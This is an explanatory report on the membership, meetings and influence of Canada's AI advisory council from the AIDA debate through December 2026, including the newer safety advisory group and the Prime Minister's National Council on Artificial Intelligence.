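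Turnbull was responding to complaints about how the government had prepared AIDA. Ana Brandusescu, an AI governance researcher at McGill University, had told the committee that there had been "no demonstrable public consultation" and that ISED had largely excluded civil society and labour organisations from the drafting. She thought one result was a bill without workers' rights. Bianca Wylie of the consultancy Digital Public wanted Parliament to drop AIDA altogether. She argued that AI in a hospital and AI in a factory cause different problems, and that people who work in those places should help decide what rules they need. Wylie disagreed more fundamentally with the council, whose members had favoured a broad law with flexible mechanisms under it.

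The government replied that it had consulted more than 300 stakeholders, including universities, companies, privacy experts and consumer groups. Turnbull added that some witnesses thought it reasonable to table a framework first and then consult widely on amendments. Turnbull also said the government had shown the committee its amendments in advance, which was unusual. Another MP objected that all 300 consultations had taken place after the government tabled the bill, and counted 216 with business and only 28 with academics.

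The reply is a reasonable defence of the amendments, but it doesn't address the complaint about the original bill. By the time those consultations began, ISED had already chosen a single law for the whole economy and placed the commissioner inside the department. The council could not stand in for the public either, because its members were government appointees who met in private. The council's public awareness working group had recommended wider public dialogue on AI seven months before the government tabled AIDA.

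Some people who accepted the complaint still wanted the law. Casovan, who had belonged to that working group, called the process "problematic" but told MPs they were moving "way too slowly". In April 2023 Casovan and 75 other researchers had signed a letter urging the government to go ahead with AIDA.

### Members' public disagreements

The meeting summaries attribute opinions to "members", which hides how much they disagreed about the bill. Bengio publicly urged Parliament to pass it. Teresa Scassa, a law professor whose appointment to the council the University of Ottawa announced in 2019, criticised the bill's structure, which left central questions to later regulations.

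Bengio and Scassa were weighing different risks. If AI was advancing faster than Parliament could legislate, an imperfect law that officials could improve might be better than none. But a law without its main rules gives MPs little to judge when they vote and lets the government decide later how strict the law will be.

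## New members and newer advisory bodies, 2025 to December 2026

On 6 March 2025, two months after AIDA lapsed, Minister François-Philippe Champagne announced the council's new membership. The new co-chairs were Diane Gutiw, who leads AI research at the consulting firm CGI, and Olivier Blais, who co-founded the Quebec company Moov AI. Champagne also launched a separate advisory group on AI risks and published a guide to help organisations follow the voluntary code on generative AI. Six more organisations signed the code, bringing the total to 46.

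The Government of Canada gave only a general reason for its choice of members, promising "a diverse range of perspectives". Champagne said the day's announcements would help Canadians benefit from AI safely while companies developed it responsibly. Hemmadi wrote in The Logic that the government had recast the council "with a stronger industry focus".

### Who sits on the council now

ISED listed 11 members in August 2026. Five are company executives: Gutiw, Blais, Mèlika Carroll of the AI developer Cohere, Nicole Janssen of the AI company AltaML, and Rex Lee of the retailer Canadian Tire. Another five come from CIFAR and the three national institutes: Elissa Strome of CIFAR, Yoshua Bengio and Valérie Pisano of Mila, Glenda Crisp of Vector and Cam Linke of Amii. The last is Natiea Vinson, chief executive of the First Nations Technology Council.

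| Background | Members in May 2019 | Members in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 5 | 5 |
| CIFAR and the three institutes | 4 | 5 |
| Law and ethics | 4 | 0 |
| Government science posts | 2 | 0 |
| Indigenous organisations | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 11 |

Hemmadi's description is accurate, although the council has no more executives than it had in 2019. Executives hold a larger share of the seats because the council shrank. Janssen told Hemmadi that there were now more business representatives, but she was presumably comparing the new council with the one just before it.

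The bigger change since 2019 is the loss of members from outside business and the AI institutes. The founding council included Ian Kerr and Teresa Scassa, who held research chairs in technology law and information law, according to Ottawa Business Journal's *MindBridge CEO Fathi, University of Ottawa profs join feds’ AI advisory council*. The current council has no legal scholar. This matters more because the government did not give up on new laws after AIDA, and its 2026 strategy promises legislation on consumer privacy and online safety.

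The institutes' seats have also changed. Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Sutton, two of the field's best-known scientists, have left the council, and the institutes' chief executives now sit alongside Bengio, the only remaining university professor. Vinson's appointment gives an Indigenous organisation a seat for the first time since the launch, unless the 2021 renewal already did. Trade unions and consumer groups still have no seats.

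Carroll's seat raises the most obvious question about conflicts of interest, because she runs Cohere's government affairs and public policy. In December 2024 the federal government announced $240 million for Cohere under its computing strategy, as an MP recalled in Comité permanent de la science et de la recherche's *Témoignages* (2025), the transcript of a House of Commons committee hearing. Three months later Carroll joined a council whose terms cover computing investment. Nothing published suggests that she has misused the position. But if she is an individual member, the rules forbid her to speak for Cohere on the council, which is hard to keep to in practice because her job is to represent the company to governments.

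### The Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group

Bengio chairs the new group on AI risks, which works with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government launched the institute in November 2024 to research the dangers of AI and test new models. According to ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*, the group advises the minister and the institute on safety research, emerging risks, standards, developments abroad and the institute's priorities.

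Most of its 10 members are researchers:

- Bengio and Strome, who also sit on the council;
- Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, who studies deep learning and has worked at OpenAI;
- David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, who led a team at the AI company Anthropic that tested whether its models behaved as intended;
- David Lie, also of Toronto, a computer security specialist;
- Golnoosh Farnadi of McGill University, who works on fairness in algorithms;
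- Joelle Pineau, also of McGill, who led Meta's main AI research team when she was appointed;
- Adam White of the University of Alberta, the scientific director of Amii;
- Deval Pandya, head of AI engineering at Vector;
- Deborah Raji, who studies how to evaluate AI systems and hold their makers accountable.

The group has much the same rules as the council, including two-year terms and an ISED veto over joint reports. It is supposed to meet more often, every six to eight weeks. Under its rules, summaries "could be published", but ISED's page for the group has none.

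Champagne had long argued that Canada needed to both encourage AI use and build public trust, and Hemmadi saw the split into two bodies as reflecting those priorities. The split also makes practical sense. Whether an AI model might deceive its users is a technical question, and a council of executives meeting for 90 minutes is unlikely to make much progress on it. Specialists can also tell the institute which research is worth funding.

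The drawback is that many decisions involve both subjects. A rule requiring safety tests before a company releases a system, for example, would affect both how quickly businesses adopt AI and how much harm it does. The members' early comments to Hemmadi show how differently the two groups might approach such a rule. Janssen said Canada wasn't capturing a "massive opportunity", and hoped the safety group would show how to deal with risks without creating new fears. Duvenaud, on the safety group, worried about job losses and the long-term effects of machines that exceed human abilities, and said that "no one actually has a good plan".

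Bengio and Strome are the only formal link between the two groups. The council's terms still include AI safety research and governance, so it could take up these questions itself, but it has less expertise in them than it had in 2019.

### How often the council has met

Going by the published summaries, the council reached its target of four to six meetings a year in 2022 and 2023 but has fallen far below it since. ISED published no summaries for 2024, one for 2025, and none for 2026 as of late August.

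There are no meeting summaries for 2024, probably because the members' appointments had run out and the government did not replace them until March 2025. The missing summaries do not prove that the council never met that year. The government had renewed the council in November 2021, so two-year appointments made then would have ended in November 2023. At that month's meeting, ISED's deputy minister, Simon Kennedy, thanked members for their work "throughout the term". He also suggested that the council return to AI safety and international policy at a later meeting, so he evidently expected it to continue. Between the two terms, the government launched both the AI Safety Institute and its national computing strategy.

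The lack of meeting summaries after June 2025 is harder to explain, because the new members' terms were still running. ISED states that it will continue to post summaries after meetings, and it has kept at least some of the council's other pages current. Blais's biography, for example, mentions a decision he made in early 2026. The most likely explanation is that the council met rarely, or not at all, in the 14 months to August 2026, but ISED may also have stopped posting the summaries. ISED could settle the question by publishing a list of meeting dates.

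### The June 2025 meeting

The only published meeting of the new council took place on 25 June 2025, almost four months after the relaunch. Deputy Minister Philip Jennings and the co-chairs opened the meeting. Members introduced themselves and described their goals, which suggests they had not met as a group before.

Treasury Board Secretariat officials presented the government's strategy for using AI in the federal public service. The strategy was meant to speed up adoption, remove barriers and coordinate the work centrally. Members recommended reusing open-source tools, measuring what AI systems achieved, and sharing successful ones across departments so that each did not have to start again. They also thought the government should work more closely with private companies and deal with obstacles such as its complex procurement rules.

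The advice on procurement is sensible, and in 2020 the commercialisation working group had also wanted the government to buy more AI. But several members work for companies that sell AI systems or services, so they could benefit from easier government purchasing. ISED did not record who made the suggestion or whether anyone declared an interest.

The second presentation was about Canada's G7 presidency. The official preparing the G7's AI agenda described plans to promote AI adoption, address AI's links with energy, and help more people take part in the digital economy. G7 leaders had already published a statement on AI that month, which led to a competition for public-sector AI projects and a roadmap for adoption. Members wanted Canada to keep using the G7 to promote its AI companies and research, and to learn from other G7 members about adopting AI and the future of work.

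The council took up both subjects after the main decisions had been made. The Secretariat was presenting the implementation of its strategy, and the G7 leaders had already agreed their statement. In 2022, by contrast, officials asked for comments on rules they were still revising. Safety and regulation do not appear in the June 2025 summary, although members spent much of the November 2023 meeting on them. That fits the council's new focus on adoption, but one meeting does not establish a pattern. Jennings closed by promising to work with the co-chairs on topics for future meetings.

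### The AI Strategy Task Force

In September 2025 the government announced a different group, the AI Strategy Task Force, to advise on its next national AI strategy. The task force was part of a 30-day "national sprint" that also included a public consultation. Its 28 members each covered one of eight themes and were to consult their own networks, according to ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*.

Gutiw was assigned to research and talent, and Blais to adoption. ISED named them as co-chairs of the council, but the council as a body had no stated role. Vinson, a third council member, covered education and skills, as did Sarah Ryan of the Canadian Union of Public Employees. Ryan's inclusion gave organised labour a place it lacked on the council. Pineau, from the safety group, worked on safety and public trust. By then she was Cohere's chief AI officer, although ISED's safety group biography lists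 her job at Meta.

The members' submissions totalled 348 pages. The government used AI tools to help prepare its official report on them, while a reporter read them all for BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*. Blais proposed an "AI Readiness Fund" to modernise the data systems of governments and companies, because AI works badly on fragmented and outdated ones. He wanted training for workers other than engineers. He thought Canada should avoid relying entirely on foreign computing infrastructure but could not afford to rebuild everything at home.

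Gutiw called for a funded national strategy on AI literacy, simpler data rules based on national standards, and "sandboxes", controlled settings where organisations can try out new systems. She also wanted guidelines for "pragmatic sovereignty", an idea she explained to the Commons science and research committee in November 2025. She introduced herself there as the council's co-chair but said her remarks drew on her own 30 years of experience. She argued that Canada should first decide what it must protect, such as data, intellectual property and talent, and then what it would give up to collaborate, with whom, and for what benefit.

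Vinson made the most specific requests of the three. She asked for $5.2 billion to close the gap in First Nations internet access by 2030 and for a share of the government's $2 billion computing programme to go to Indigenous governments and organisations.

### What AI for All took up

The government launched the new strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. Its main target is to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* sets out the plan in full.

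The strategy reflects Gutiw's priority most fully, creating a National AI Literacy Initiative with basic training open to everyone, although other task force members had also asked for better AI education. Its "build-partner-buy" approach to infrastructure resembles what both co-chairs proposed. Canada would build key systems itself where possible, and otherwise work with allies or buy what is on the market. The strategy does not include Blais's fund. The nearest equivalent is $200 million for linking and using health data, which covers only one of the sectors he had in mind.

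Vinson got much less from the strategy, which promises more fibre and satellite connections but sets aside no money for First Nations. Its one specific action on Indigenous-led AI concerns culture and language.

AI for All never mentions the council. In his opening message, the minister credits the task force and more than 11,000 public submissions. The strategy provides $50 million to expand the AI Safety Institute but does not mention the group that advises on the institute's priorities. The government promises to keep the plan under review but does not assign any of that work to the council.

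Three council members had contributed to the strategy through the task force, so the government had not necessarily abandoned the council. But they did so in individual submissions. By August 2026, ISED had published no record of the council discussing the strategy as a group, even though the new members were supposed to help with adoption and computing.

### The Prime Minister's National Council

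The job of advising on how the AI for All strategy should develop went to a new body, the National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which Prime Minister Mark Carney launched on 2 October 2026. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the council's subjects include AI adoption, support for leading Canadian companies, computing infrastructure, safety and the protection of democracy. A small team in the Privy Council Office supports the council, and ministers remain responsible for decisions.

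The National Council has 13 members, including Bengio and Pisano, who both come from Mila and also sit on the older council. Gutiw and Blais are not members. Two other members, the economist Ajay Agrawal and Patrick Pichette, had served on the task force. Pichette, a former venture capitalist, now runs the new federal agency Digital Transformation Canada and has an ex officio seat.

Investors and business figures are prominent on the new council. *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council* (Hemmadi, 2026) singled out Jordan Jacobs of Radical Ventures, an early investor in Cohere, and Sanja Fidler, who runs the start-up Veeda AI. The other members include Eric Lamarre of the consulting firm McKinsey, the former banker Louis Vachon, and Jody Thomas, a former national security adviser. Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI governance at Johns Hopkins University,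 brings some of the expertise the older council lost. *Prime Minister launches national council to advise government on AI transformation* (Dino, 2026) describes her as a law professor.

Carney's office told The Canadian Press that he will take an "active role" in setting the agenda, particularly where departments' responsibilities overlap (BNN Bloomberg, *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory*, 2026). This should help with problems that no single department can solve, such as the use of AI across the public service. Members can still disagree with him, but he will help decide what they discuss, which fits awkwardly with the government's description of their advice as "independent". He also chose the members, including Senator Thomas Pitfield, who was his principal secretary, and the head of a federal agency.

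### The council's position in December 2026

In November 2026 ISED still said that the National Council's work would "build on, rather than replace" the contributions of the older council and the safety group. With this statement, ISED made clear that the government had not abolished either body, but it did not promise future meetings or new work.

The government has not clearly divided the subjects between the two councils. A spokesperson for Carney's office said the older council was more focused on technical advice to the minister, according to paNOW's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take ‘active role’ in new AI advisory* (2026). This is an odd description, since the government had filled that council with executives and institute heads, and in 2025 had used the word "technical" for the safety group's advice. The older council's only published discussion since then was about adoption, procurement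 and the G7. Almost everything on the National Council's list also falls within the older council's terms. The clearest difference is that the National Council advises the prime minister, while the older council mainly advises a minister.

The older council also competes with two more specialised ones. The government launched an advisory council on AI and culture in March 2026, and another on AI and labour held its first meeting on 5 October. In his task force submission, David Naylor, a former president of the University of Toronto, had advised the government to avoid new AI agencies and structures and to use a temporary, high-level group to produce one integrated plan.

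The government will soon have to decide whether to renew the council's members, whose two-year terms end in March 2027 if they began with the March 2025 announcement. Under the ISED terms of reference, any institute heads with ex officio seats would remain even if the minister renewed nobody. The safety group's first terms end at about the same time, so the government will have to decide on both bodies within weeks of each other. It could also let the appointments lapse, as it seems to have done in November 2023, after which it took more than 15 months to name new members.
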